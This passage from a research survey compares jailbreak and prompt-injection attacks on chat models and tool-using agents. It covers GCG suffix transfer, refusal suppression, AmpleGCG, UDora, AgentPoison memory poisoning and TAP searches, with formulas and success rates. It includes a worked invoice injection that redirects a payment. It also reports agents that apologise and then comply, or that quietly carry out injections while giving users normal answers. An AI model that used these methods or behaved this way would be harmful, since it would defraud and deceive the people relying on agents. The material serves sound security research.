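| I-GCG | 74 | 8 | 2 |
| Handwritten template with suffix | 100 | 9 | 44 |

Transfer works very well on GPT-3.5, although asking plainly 15 times already succeeded on more than half of the requests. On GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the best suffixes roughly doubled the success rate of asking plainly, but with 100 requests a gap that small could be partly chance. On Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, no attack that used only a suffix did better than asking plainly. The handwritten template reached 44%, but the test doesn't separate its effect from the suffix's.

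Optimised suffixes transferred poorly to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but the two models were not robust in general. In the same study, templates that disguise the request succeeded on up to 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4, though with a larger budget of 36 calls. Two of the five GCG suffixes came from the original public GCG code, so developers had plenty of time to train against them, but the newer attacks did little better. I think transferred suffixes owe much of their reputation to results on GPT-3.5.

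### Similar refusal mechanisms

Attacks may transfer because different models refuse in similar ways internally. Earlier work found that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds to a direction in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Researchers find this direction by averaging the activations over many harmful requests and subtracting the average over many harmless ones. The model tends to refuse a request whose activations point far along this direction.

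Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, built an attack on this finding, called IRIS. It adds a second term to the loss:

L(x) = −(1 − β) log p(y | x) + β Σ (r · h)²

Here r is the refusal direction and h is the activations at the last token of the input, summed over the model's layers. Setting β to 0 gives GCG's loss, and the researchers got their best results with β at 0.75. They also replaced the stock target reply y, "Sure, here is", with what the source model writes when they remove the refusal direction from its activations.

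With Llama-3 as the only source model, the new loss raised GCG's transfer from 12% to 82% on Vicuna, and from 44% and 8% to 90% on two versions of Mistral. Transfer to Llama-2 remained low, at 8%. These results are consistent with a shared refusal mechanism, but a simpler explanation is that plain GCG's suffixes rarely worked even on Llama-3 itself, where they succeeded on only 2% of requests, compared with 58% with the new loss.

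Huang and colleagues then tested the best suffix from Llama-3 on closed models with 50 new requests. They combined their loss with GCG and also with AutoDAN, a genetic search that starts from human-written jailbreaks.

| Search on Llama-3 (% of requests) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GCG with refusal suppression | 86 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 14 | 60 | 56 |
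| AutoDAN with refusal suppression | 90 | 52 | 86 | 76 |

On GPT-4o, AutoDAN reached 56% without any refusal suppression, and the new loss raised this to 76%, the figure in the paper's abstract. The loss also added 20 points to the other search. The attack worked on early reasoning models too, reaching 48% on o1-preview and 66% on o3-mini.

AutoDAN's results depend heavily on the set-up. Liao and Sun, who ran it on Llama-2 and Vicuna, got at most 4% on GPT-3.5 and 0% on GPT-4. Huang and colleagues used a different source model and judge, and reported the result for the best prompt from a batch. DSN also suppresses refusals. Zhou and colleagues describe its transfer to closed models as strong, but it reached only 13% on GPT-4o in Luo and Han's test, which did not include IRIS.

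### Suffixes that capture attention

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines what a GCG suffix does inside the model. Chat software places a few special tokens between the user's text and the reply. As the model processes these tokens, its attention mechanism gathers information from everything earlier in the prompt, and the model uses that information to start its reply.

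The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to these final tokens. Nearly all of the attacks failed. Most still failed when the researchers started the model's reply with an agreeable opening, so the suffix does more than produce the word "Sure". In the reverse test, they replaced a failed attack's attention output at the final tokens with the output from a successful attack on the same request. The model then complied in most of the 300 pairs tested.

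To measure how far a suffix takes over, they calculated its share of the attention output at the last token:

share = (Y_suffix · Y) / (Y · Y)

Y is the whole output, a list of numbers, and Y_suffix is the part that comes from the suffix. Suppose Y is (4, 2), with (3, 2) coming from the suffix and (1, 0) from the rest of the prompt. The suffix's share is then (3×4 + 2×2) / (4² + 2²) = 16/20, or 80%, and the rest of the prompt's share is 20%. GCG suffixes had shares about one and a half times those of other added texts, including a handwritten jailbreak, and the forbidden request contributed very little. Later tokens of the reply can still attend to the request directly, which is presumably how the answer stays on topic.

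Suffixes with larger shares also worked on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small open model. Changing GCG to reward attention from the final tokens to the suffix raised the average suffix's success rate from 11% to 21% of requests on Gemma2, and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1. Weakening the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to the final tokens cut GCG's success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models.

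This is good evidence about why one suffix works on many requests, but only indirect evidence about transfer, because the researchers made and tested each suffix on the same model. If refusal in other models also depends on the final tokens, a suffix that dominates those tokens in one model might do so in another. Testing this would require the target's weights, so nobody outside the company could do it for a closed model.

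### Training on another model's outputs

Zou and colleagues had a different explanation for their high success rates on GPT-3.5. Vicuna is a partial copy of ChatGPT, because its developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies. In image recognition, attacks transfer much better between a model and its copies than between unrelated models.

They proposed training close copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks on Claude and GPT-4 improved. They ran part of this test and found that suffixes from Llama models trained on Claude's outputs transferred better than suffixes from other sources. But that result is an average over several closed models, so it doesn't show that Claude in particular became easier to attack.

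Later data from Nurlanov and colleagues don't support the explanation. They attacked GPT-3.5 with suffixes from one source model at a time, and succeeded on 51% of requests with Vicuna, 51% with Llama-3, 68% with Llama-2 and 71% with Qwen. If training on ChatGPT's replies mattered most, Vicuna's suffixes should have worked best. But the sample is small, and Vicuna's score may be low because it is so easy to jailbreak that even weak suffixes work on it. GPT-3.5 may also have been an easy target, as the 56% success rate for plain repeated requests suggests.

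### Overfitting, and adding source models

A search can also overfit to the source model. Zou and colleagues tracked one 500-step run on their four source models. During the first half, the loss fell and success on closed models rose. After that, the loss kept falling slowly, but success on closed models declined. GCG returns the suffix with the lowest loss, which in this run was not the one that worked best on closed models.

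Suffix length has a similar effect. Nurlanov and colleagues ran their search on Llama-2, where suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens worked better on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute poor transfer to superfluous constraints in the search objective. GCG's fixed opening for the model's response could be one such constraint, since it penalises suffixes that would make the model agree in other words.

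The obvious way to keep the search from relying on one source model's quirks is to use more source models. When Zou and colleagues added the two Guanaco models, the attack's success rate rose from 3% to 38% on Claude 1 but fell from 35% to 29% on GPT-4. With so few runs, part of either change could be due to chance.

GCG limits which models an attacker can combine. Its gradient has one number for each token in the vocabulary, so gradients from different models are easy to add only when the models share a tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens and Qwen about 152,000, and only 11% of Qwen's tokens exist in Llama-2's vocabulary. RAILS, a search method from Nurlanov and colleagues, avoids this problem by changing tokens at random, which needs no gradient. It converts each candidate back into ordinary text, tokenises that text separately for each source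 model, and adds up the losses, giving more weight to models that the suffix hasn't yet broken.

They tested this in January 2026 on closed models from 2023 and 2024, with up to 20 suffixes per request.

| Source models (% of requests) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 68 | 15 | 32 |
| Llama-2, Vicuna | 71 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-2, Qwen | 78 | 15 | 46 |
| Llama-2, Vicuna, Qwen | 83 | 12 | 51 |
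| Llama-3, Vicuna, Qwen | 61 | 22 | 42 |

Adding Vicuna, which has the same tokeniser as Llama-2, made almost no difference. Adding Qwen helped on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that searching across tokenisers is the key to transfer. That may be right, but Qwen also comes from a different company and has different training data, and either difference could explain the gain.

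Their headline results, 83%, 22% and 51%, use the best set of source models for each target. An attacker would have to know in advance which set to use, or use extra calls to find out. The set that did best on GPT-3.5 and Gemini reached 12% on GPT-4 Turbo, below the 19.5% that the researchers quote for GCG. The percentages are consistent with a test of 41 requests, which would make 12% five requests and 22% nine.

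### Sending many suffixes

The lowest loss is a poor guide to which suffix will transfer, so an attacker can keep many suffixes and try them all. Liao and Sun found one reason low-loss suffixes fail. The loss covers the whole target reply, so it can be low overall while the first token remains unlikely. The model then starts with "Sorry" and refuses. When they kept every suffix GCG had tried on Llama-2, instead of only the one with the lowest loss, the share of requests with at least one successful suffix rose from 20% to 77%.

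AmpleGCG is a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned to write a suffix for a given request. Its training data consisted of successful suffixes collected for several hundred requests. It writes 200 suffixes in about four seconds, with no new search. The version used against the closed targets was trained on suffixes from the two Vicuna and two Guanaco models.

| Suffixes tried per request (% broken) | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
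|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from GCG | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 140 from GCG | 28 | 56 | 2 |
| 200 from AmpleGCG | 74 | 92 | 6 |
| 400 from AmpleGCG | 80 | 98 | 12 |

The generator clearly outperforms a set of old suffixes on GPT-3.5. On GPT-4, trying 400 suffixes on each of 50 requests took 20,000 messages and succeeded on six of the requests. Transfer loses much of its appeal at this volume, because a provider can easily notice so many repeats.

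It takes less work to find one good suffix and reuse it. Huang and colleagues used GCG to make 50 suffixes, each for a single request, and tried every suffix on all 50 requests. On one version of Mistral, the suffixes transferred successfully for 22% of requests when each was used only on its own request, but the best single suffix worked on 82%. Choosing that suffix required 2,500 replies from the target but no output probabilities. The 82% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose and scored the suffix on the same requests.

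### Models released in 2026

There is little evidence on transfer to models released in 2026. Luo and Han left the most capable commercial models out of their main comparison, partly because their attacks almost never succeeded on those models in pilot runs. They tested defences on two small 2026 models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with reasoning switched off. For these models, they report only the average percentage by which each defence reduced the success of five attacks, two of which use transferred suffixes.

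That percentage is undefined for an attack that never works, so each of the five attacks must have succeeded on at least one of the 200 requests on both models before the defences were in place, though that request might have worked without the attack. The near-zero pilot results may partly reflect how the provider treated the researchers' account, because, as Luo and Han point out, providers can apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations.

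## What changes when the target is an agent

Most success rates for the suffix attacks above count harmful replies from a chatbot, but an agent does its damage through tool calls. These rates can overstate the danger, because an agent may agree to a request but fail to carry it out. They can also understate it, because models often use tools to carry out requests that they would refuse in chat.

### Agreeing and acting

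Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice to transfer $500 to the attacker's account. The attacker has two versions of the text and runs each one 100 times against a copy of the agent. With invented numbers:

| How far the agent gets (runs out of 100) | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to make the transfer | 90 | 50 |
| Calls the transfer tool | 60 | 45 |
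| Enters the attacker's account number and the right amount | 20 | 40 |
| Money reaches the attacker | 15 | 36 |

An agent that agrees to an attacker's request may still go back to the user's task without calling any tool. If the request is for a bank transfer, the agent may call the transfer tool but copy the supplier's account number from the invoice instead of the attacker's. Even a correct call fails if the balance is too low or the bank asks for a code.

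GCG's usual loss measures only how likely an agreeable opening is, so a search with that loss would keep a version that gets more agreement over one that gets more money. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that making a model more compliant does not mean it will make the tool call the attacker wants. An attacker could instead score whether the attack succeeds, but that score is only a yes or a no, and Chen et al. note that random suffixes almost never produce a yes.

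The gap between intent and outcome is large in practice. In Hofer and colleagues' language-model search, a judge model scored each attack by whether the agent's first response showed an intent to obey. The judge passed every attack that worked, but only 52% of the attacks it passed against Qwen3-4B succeeded, and only 29% against GPT-5. Some of the others were probably misjudged, but on Qwen the attacks often failed during execution.

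A prompt that reduces refusals can make the attack less successful. In *UDora*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2025) tested a handwritten jailbreak template on two small open models, counting an attack as successful when the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. On Llama-3.1-8B, which often refused, the template raised the success rate from 40% to 81%. On Ministral-8B, which rarely refused anyway, it lowered the rate from 82% to 67% because the agent more often failed to call the right tool.

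### Getting the text to work inside the agent

Hofer and colleagues got better results with GCG when the target reply was a plain sentence in which the agent confirms the specific act, such as deleting all the files in a directory, than when it was the tool call itself. A tool call in JSON, a common data format, takes many tokens, and one misplaced bracket breaks it. A confirmation like this is closer to the attacker's goal than "Sure", but it only states an intent to act.

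Tokenisation causes another problem. GCG chooses tokens, but the attacker can only plant text, which the agent's software splits into tokens again. If the search picks "will" followed by "ing", the software may read "willing" as one token, and the model then gets an input that the search never tested. The words around the planted text can also change how it splits. Hofer and colleagues therefore rejected any candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back. They also allowed only printable ASCII characters, so that the attack would stay intact in the JSON or YAML that tools return.

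The agent may also behave differently on each run. It can open other files first or word its plan differently, so that the attack text appears in a context the attacker did not prepare for. For this reason, Hofer and colleagues ran every finished injection six times. However, the agent's context already contains the names of its tools and the format for calling them, which helps the attacker because the planted text doesn't have to supply them.

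Long tasks give an attack more chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes a five-step task about 59% of the time. Agents that notice errors can do better, since they can often correct a failed call and continue. An agent may also start a harmful task and then refuse to finish it. In chat, the user may have already seen harmful information before the refusal, but an agent that stops before sending a harmful email, for example, has done much less harm.

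### Refusals that do not carry over

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when they control a web browser. Its test suite, BrowserART, has 100 harmful behaviours. In 47, the agent has to write something harmful and spread it, for example by email. The other 53 involve harmful interactions, such as guessing someone's password, where each click may look harmless on its own. Most of the tests ran on imitation websites.

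Each behaviour has a matching chat request. When the researchers asked directly, GPT-4o went along with 12 of the 100 requests in chat and 74 in the browser. To find the cause, they put about 25,000 tokens of an unrelated web page in front of the chat requests, which made little difference for any model except Gemini 1.5. Giving the models dummy tools also made little difference. The researchers suspect that developers had not trained the models to refuse in realistic agent settings, but they did not test this.

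The researchers also tried four attacks on the behaviours each agent had refused. One was a fixed opening that told the agent it was in a sandbox. Two were ready-made suffixes, one produced by running GCG on smaller models and the other by a random search on GPT-4. For the fourth, some of the researchers rewrote the requests by hand. The table shows how many behaviours each agent attempted. Every attack row includes the behaviours the agent had already attempted when asked plainly.

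| Behaviours attempted (of 100) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 74 | 13 | 22 | 11 | 10 |
| Sandbox opening | 94 | 18 | 37 | 11 | 12 |
| GCG suffix | 89 | 20 | 30 | 14 | 17 |
| Random-search suffix | 82 | 21 | 22 | 12 | 23 |
| Human rewrites | 98 | 63 | 70 | 40 | 73 |

With o1-preview, human rewrites jailbroke the agent on 50 of the 87 behaviours it had refused, and the GCG suffix did so on 7. This comparison favours the humans, who could tailor each request, while each suffix was a single text that nobody had optimised for these agents. The scores also count attempts, so an agent that tried to guess a password counted as jailbroken whether or not it got in.

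Some of these agents apologised, said they could not help, and then did what the user had asked. A test that looks for refusal phrases would count these runs as safe. An injection can also succeed without appearing in the agent's reply. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!* separates successful injections that the agent reports in its final reply from those it carries out while giving the user a normal answer. A tester therefore has to check the tool calls.

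Later studies mostly agree that refusals weaken when a model has tools, but they disagree on how much. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote chat and tool versions of the same harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They took the requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how often it made an unsafe tool call in the matching tool version:

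share that fails to carry over = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 requests in chat, but made an unsafe call on the tool versions of about 150 of those, or 52%. The share was 29% for Mistral-7B, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 13% for Gemma-3-27B and 10% for Command R 7B. Fixed rules checked each call for problems such as a missing authorisation, so scoring didn't require a judge model. The tool versions were worded differently from the chat versions because they named specific tools, which may explain part of the effect.

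Command R's low figure is also weak evidence of safety, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. A version that was better at using tools might do much worse.

In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), refusals of harmful requests fell from 58% in chat format to 3% in agent format, with the same model and the same requests. The effect was much smaller in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tested models that handle images. Every model's rate of failing to refuse rose with tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

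*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with tools still encode substantial information about harmfulness, but their threshold for refusing changes. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before any instruction to act. BrowserART's dummy tools had little effect, so the effect of tool availability probably varies between models.

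### Whether a jailbroken agent stays competent

A jailbreak might confuse an agent so much that it can't do anything useful for the attacker. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to check this. It has 110 malicious tasks, such as fraud and harassment, each requiring two to eight simulated tools. Every task has a harmless counterpart that takes similar steps.

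In one task, the user asks the agent to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. The grading program checks whether the agent called all three necessary tools, called them in the right order, and wrote to the right address. A judge model decides only whether the email asks for a passport with the right personal details. An agent can get partial credit, but one that agrees to help and calls no tools gets none.

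Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused this task when asked directly. When the request used a handwritten jailbreak template, the model searched for forgers and opened the first site, which gave no contact address. It then tried the second site, found an address, and sent a correct order.

The template raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average benchmark score from 13.5% to 68.7%. Claude scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks it did not refuse and 82.0% on the harmless ones. The corresponding scores were 84.2% and 89.9% for GPT-4o, and 69.8% and 79.9% for GPT-4o mini. These agents kept most of their competence, though GPT-4o mini lost about ten points. Small differences mean little because the two averages don't cover the same set of tasks: the malicious average excludes refused tasks. The tasks were also fairly easy, and harder ones might reveal a larger loss.

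The template did not work on some models. Claude 3 Haiku refused slightly more often with it than without, and Llama-3.1-405B's score stayed at 4.3%.

AgentHarm also supports BrowserART's main finding. When the researchers rewrote tasks so that a chatbot could answer them without tools, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 50% to 73%. With the jailbreak template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the chat requests but only 30% of the agent tasks. A jailbreak that looks weak against a chatbot may therefore work well against an agent on the same model.

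### Gradient-guided attacks built for agents

Agents usually reason before they act, which is a problem for GCG because its target is a fixed opening. UDora, the attack that Zhang, Yang and Li introduced, works with the agent's own reasoning instead:

1. Run the agent on the current attack text, and record its reasoning and the probabilities of its tokens.
2. Find the places in the reasoning where the name of the attacker's tool would fit best.
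3. Write the name into those places.
4. Change the attack text, as GCG does, to make the name more likely there.
5. Run the agent again, and repeat until it calls the tool.

Testing every place separately would take too many runs, so UDora estimates the fit from the probabilities it already has:

fit = (number of matching tokens + average probability) / (number of tokens in the name + 1)

The average covers the matching tokens and the first one that fails to match. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to call "send_money", which splits into "send", "_" and "money", and the agent's reasoning mentions "send_email". The first two tokens match, with probabilities of 0.9 and 1.0. The third doesn't, but "money" had a probability of 0.2 where the agent wrote "email". The average is 0.7, so the fit is (2 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.675. Where nothing matches and "send" had a probability of 0.01, the fit is 0.0025.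 The search therefore starts where the agent was already close to naming the tool.

On 100 injection cases, UDora's best single mode got Llama-3.1-8B to choose the attacker's tool 93% of the time, compared with 77% for GCG. On Ministral-8B, the figures were 72% and 50%. The paper's headline figures of 99% and 97% count an attack as successful if any of UDora's settings worked, which gives it several tries per case. None of these figures measure whether the agent passed the right arguments to the tool.

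GCG did as well as UDora in one test, with a 99% success rate against Ministral on AgentHarm tasks. In that test, Ministral tended to call the tool without reasoning first. This fits the explanation that reasoning makes a fixed opening a poor target.

For these tests, UDora had full access to the models. Zhang, Yang and Li also used it with only log-probabilities to attack an email agent running on GPT-4o, and got the agent to reveal the user's recent emails. They acknowledge that the attack may fail when an interface returns only text. Like *Claudini*'s algorithms, UDora could not run directly against GPT-6 Astra or Claude. It needs the agent's exact reasoning, not a summary, as well as probabilities.

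*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) applies gradients to a different part of the agent, the embedder it uses to search its memory. Many agents look up similar past tasks in a memory before they act. The embedder, a separate and usually smaller model, turns each text into a list of numbers, and the agent retrieves the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the new request. The attacker plants a few malicious examples in this memory, each containing a trigger phrase. The attack searches for a trigger that makes the numbers for any request containing it far from those of ordinary requests and close to those of the planted examples. It also rejects triggers that read unnaturally or rarely lead to the harmful action.

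Across three agents (one for driving, one for answering questions and one for health records), the attack got the agent to retrieve a planted example 82% of the time and achieved its final goal 63% of the time, on average. So even when an agent retrieves the planted example, it may not do what the attacker wants.

AgentPoison needs write access to part of the agent's memory, and it needs the embedder's weights to compute gradients. Its triggers also transferred to a closed embedder from OpenAI. The language model's probabilities help the attacker check whether the agent will take the harmful action, but the attacker can estimate them by sampling replies, so withholding them is a weak defence against this attack. The attack's main practical limit is that the trigger has to appear in the user's request, which an outside attacker may be unable to arrange.

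### The same model in different agents

The prompts and software that turn a model into an agent, often called a harness, can change how easy the model is to jailbreak. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models alone and inside five scientific harnesses, using 50 harmful chemistry requests. The table shows the success rate of PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to search for jailbreak prompts.

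| PAIR success (% of requests) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| CACTUS | 36 | 60 | 66 | 24 |
| ChemToolAgent | 76 | 60 | 42 | 26 |
| Biomni | 76 | 56 | 50 | 28 |
| STELLA | 62 | 54 | 50 | 30 |
| DrugAgent | 58 | 38 | 28 | 8 |

PAIR succeeded against GPT-5.5 on at least 38% of requests in every harness, though a test of the model alone would have suggested that the attack hardly works. The effect of the harness also depends on the model. CACTUS made GPT-5.2 harder to jailbreak and GPT-5.5 much easier.

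The DrugAgent harness raised the success rate of plain requests on GPT-5.2 from 2% to 72%, counting a request as successful if any of three tries worked. No harness raised the rate on GPT-6-Luna, so a test with only plain requests would have missed the weakness that PAIR exposed in GPT-6-Luna agents.

Lee and colleagues ran PAIR only once, so differences of a few points may be chance, but most of the increases for the three newer models are too large to dismiss as noise. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and no chemist checked whether they would work. The study also doesn't identify which part of a harness causes the change. *HarnessRisk* (2026), which tested 14 combinations of model and harness, also found that the safety ranking of models can change substantially from one harness to another.

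Park and colleagues' personality tests showed how much the system message can matter even without tools. They also tried 15 role descriptions from a public collection. One attack's success rate on an older open model ranged from 4% with a performance engineer role to 64% with a philosophy tutor role, compared with 14% without a role. The wording of the roles doesn't obviously explain the differences.

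Developers can use the system message to reduce the risk. With safety reminders in Gupta and colleagues' tests, the share of refusals that failed to carry over fell from 25% to 3% on Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% on Qwen3-14B. In AgentHarm, an instruction to refuse malicious requests cut GPT-4o's score under the jailbreak template from 73% to 10%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 69% to 29%. Mistral Large 2's score stayed at about 80%. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues had not tuned the template against this instruction, and they note that a revised template might work better.

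## Gradient attacks and language-model search tested on the same agents

Most of the studies so far tested one kind of attack, each with its own tasks and measure of success. In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues tested two kinds on the same 80 agent tasks. One was GCG, a gradient-guided attack, adapted to injections. The other was Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a search by language model that needs only the agent's text and tool calls. This comparison is the most direct evidence on what an attacker loses without gradients and probabilities, although the two attacks also differed in other ways.

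### How PAIR and TAP search

TAP extends an earlier method called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. PAIR uses three models: an attacker model that writes prompts, the target, and a judge. For one forbidden request, it works as follows:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt meant to make the target comply.
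2. The target replies to that prompt, without seeing any earlier ones.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply, and decides whether the jailbreak worked.
4. If it failed, the attacker model reads the reply and the score, states what it should improve, and writes a new prompt.

A failed attempt gives GCG only one number, while PAIR gets the target's whole reply. That reply may explain why the target refused, and the attacker model can use the explanation when it writes the next prompt.

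Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations for each request, with at most three rounds in each, so PAIR made at most 90 calls to the target, compared with 256,000 evaluations for GCG. They kept the conversations short because PAIR was most likely to succeed in the first or second round. It did worse in conversations of more than 50 rounds because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. On 100 requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna-13B, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2-7B and none against Claude 2. All four models date from 2023 or early 2024.

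Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) added branching and pruning to PAIR in *Tree of Attacks* (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes several revisions of every surviving prompt, and an evaluator model removes those that no longer match the original request. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. The search ends if an answer scores 10; otherwise only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one revision per prompt and no pruning.

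Mehrotra and colleagues measured the effect of each addition on 50 requests to GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model.

| Version | Requests jailbroken | Average calls to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the off-topic filter | 72% | 55.4 |
| With one revision per prompt | 48% | 33.1 |

Branching made a larger difference than the off-topic filter. The version with one revision per prompt did much worse, even though the researchers repeated it 40 times per request to make up for its smaller search. The filter mainly saved calls and changed the number of successful requests by only six. Without it, off-topic prompts can fill all the places in the next round and push out useful ones.

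These were chatbot jailbreaks, and TAP did not always beat GCG on them. On Llama-2-7B, Mehrotra and colleagues report a 54% success rate for GCG and 4% for TAP. Chao and colleagues, using different requests and a different judge, report only 2% for GCG on the same model, so the size of GCG's lead there is very uncertain.

### The agent test

Hofer and colleagues paired each of five user tasks with each of four malicious tasks in each of AgentDojo's four domains, which gave 80 pairs. The agents ran on Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, two small open models, and on GPT-5 with medium reasoning. All three models date from 2025.

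Each GCG injection contained the attacker's goal in plain words, with 15 optimised tokens before it and 15 after. In a test on the office tasks, this arrangement succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with about 8% when all 30 tokens came before the goal and about 3% when they all came after it, as in the usual jailbreak suffix. Each GCG run had 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or 204,800 candidates in total.

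TAP used GPT-5 as the attacker model and GPT-5-mini as the evaluator. Each search started from three separate conversations and ran for five rounds. In each round, the attacker wrote three revisions per branch, and TAP kept the best eight candidates. The first round produced nine candidates and each later round produced 24, for a maximum of 105. The researchers dropped the off-topic filter because the injections almost never drifted from the attacker's goal.

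The evaluator scored the agent's first response and gave credit for partial progress, such as calling the right tool with a wrong argument. This gives the search more information than the yes-or-no result that Chen and colleagues describe.

Both attacks came in two versions. The single-task version produced an injection for one pair, using the user's request. The universal version produced a text that could surround any malicious goal, and was developed on 18 pairs from three domains. The researchers left travel booking out of this training to test the universal texts in an unfamiliar domain.

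The researchers ran each search four times and tried every finished injection six times, which makes 24 agent runs per pair, or 1,920 for each attack on each model. The universal figures are less reliable than the number of runs suggests, because they come from only four texts, and one unusually good text can raise the average a lot. In *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents*, the master's thesis behind the study, Hofer (2025) thinks this is why universal GCG did as well as single-task GCG on Qwen.

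### Results on Qwen and GPT-5

The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's task. GCG couldn't run on GPT-5, so its GPT-5 figures are for injections created using the open models.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | 23.0 | under 1 |
| GCG, universal | 24.1 | under 1 |
| TAP, single-task | 44.6 | 4.5 |
| TAP, universal | 45.2 | 4.7 |

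On Qwen, TAP succeeded almost twice as often as GCG, which succeeded about twice as often as an unoptimised injection that only stated the goal. That plain injection succeeded about 25% of the time on the Slack tasks, 20% on the banking tasks and almost never in the other two domains, or roughly 11% overall.

TAP's lead varied by task. Single-task TAP reached about 67% on the Slack tasks, but on the office tasks universal GCG did at least as well as TAP. Qwen is the only model on which the researchers ran both attacks directly. They could not run TAP on Gemma because they found no software that could serve it with tool calls in a compatible format. Gemma resisted GCG better than Qwen did, but it was worse at its users' ordinary tasks, so it may sometimes have been unable to do what the attacker asked.

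On GPT-5, the two versions of TAP had nearly the same success rate, but universal TAP broke 30% of the pairs at least once and single-task TAP about 14%. These figures are consistent if a pair counts as broken when any of its 24 runs succeeds. Universal TAP's 4.7% success rate is about 90 successful runs over 24 broken pairs, an average of about four successes in 24 runs per pair. Single-task TAP had about 86 successful runs over only 11 broken pairs, an average of about eight in 24. An attacker who can plant many copies of a text might prefer universal TAP, and one with a single chance at a known task might prefer single-task TAP.

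The universal texts for GPT-5 never worked in the travel domain, probably because they were too specific to the domains used to train them. The texts for Qwen still worked there. TAP's average success rate for travel was about 21% across the two models, and since its rate on GPT-5 was zero, its rate on Qwen must have been about 42%.

### Why GCG fell behind on Qwen

GCG runs usually ended before reaching a low loss. Of the 816 GCG injections Hofer scored, 630 ended with a loss above 4, which means that the model would give the target reply less than 2% of the time. Of those 630, 17% worked at least once, compared with 41% of the 61 injections with a loss below 2. On Qwen, the loss was still falling slowly after 800 steps, so longer runs might have helped. The result also depended heavily on the random starting tokens.

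One injection hijacked the agent every time despite its high loss of 27, probably because it also stated the attacker's goal in plain words.

TAP, by contrast, often needed little search on Qwen. Injections that claimed special authority and told the agent to drop its current task frequently succeeded on the first or second candidate. In one universal search that Hofer describes, the first candidate passed the evaluator's check after about six minutes and later succeeded in 57% of runs. The attacker model had written it without feedback from the target, using its training and a list of known injection strategies in its instructions.

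Much of TAP's lead on Qwen seems to come from GPT-5's ability to write injections, and less of it from the feedback GPT-5 received. An attacker could have asked GPT-5 for a few injections and planted them without querying Qwen.

Hofer and colleagues repeated all the TAP experiments with GPT-5-mini as the attacker model, keeping everything else the same, and the results support this explanation.

| TAP attack (% of runs) | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
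|---|---|---|
| Single-task, on Qwen3-4B | 36.6 | 44.6 |
| Universal, on Qwen3-4B | 10.7 | 45.2 |
| Single-task, on GPT-5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Universal, on GPT-5 | 0.4 | 4.7 |

With the weaker writer, universal TAP did less than half as well on Qwen as universal GCG, which had reached 24.1%. So the study shows that TAP beat GCG when GPT-5 wrote the attacks, but not that search by language model beats GCG in general. Each universal result again comes from four texts, so the true effect of the writer could be smaller than measured.

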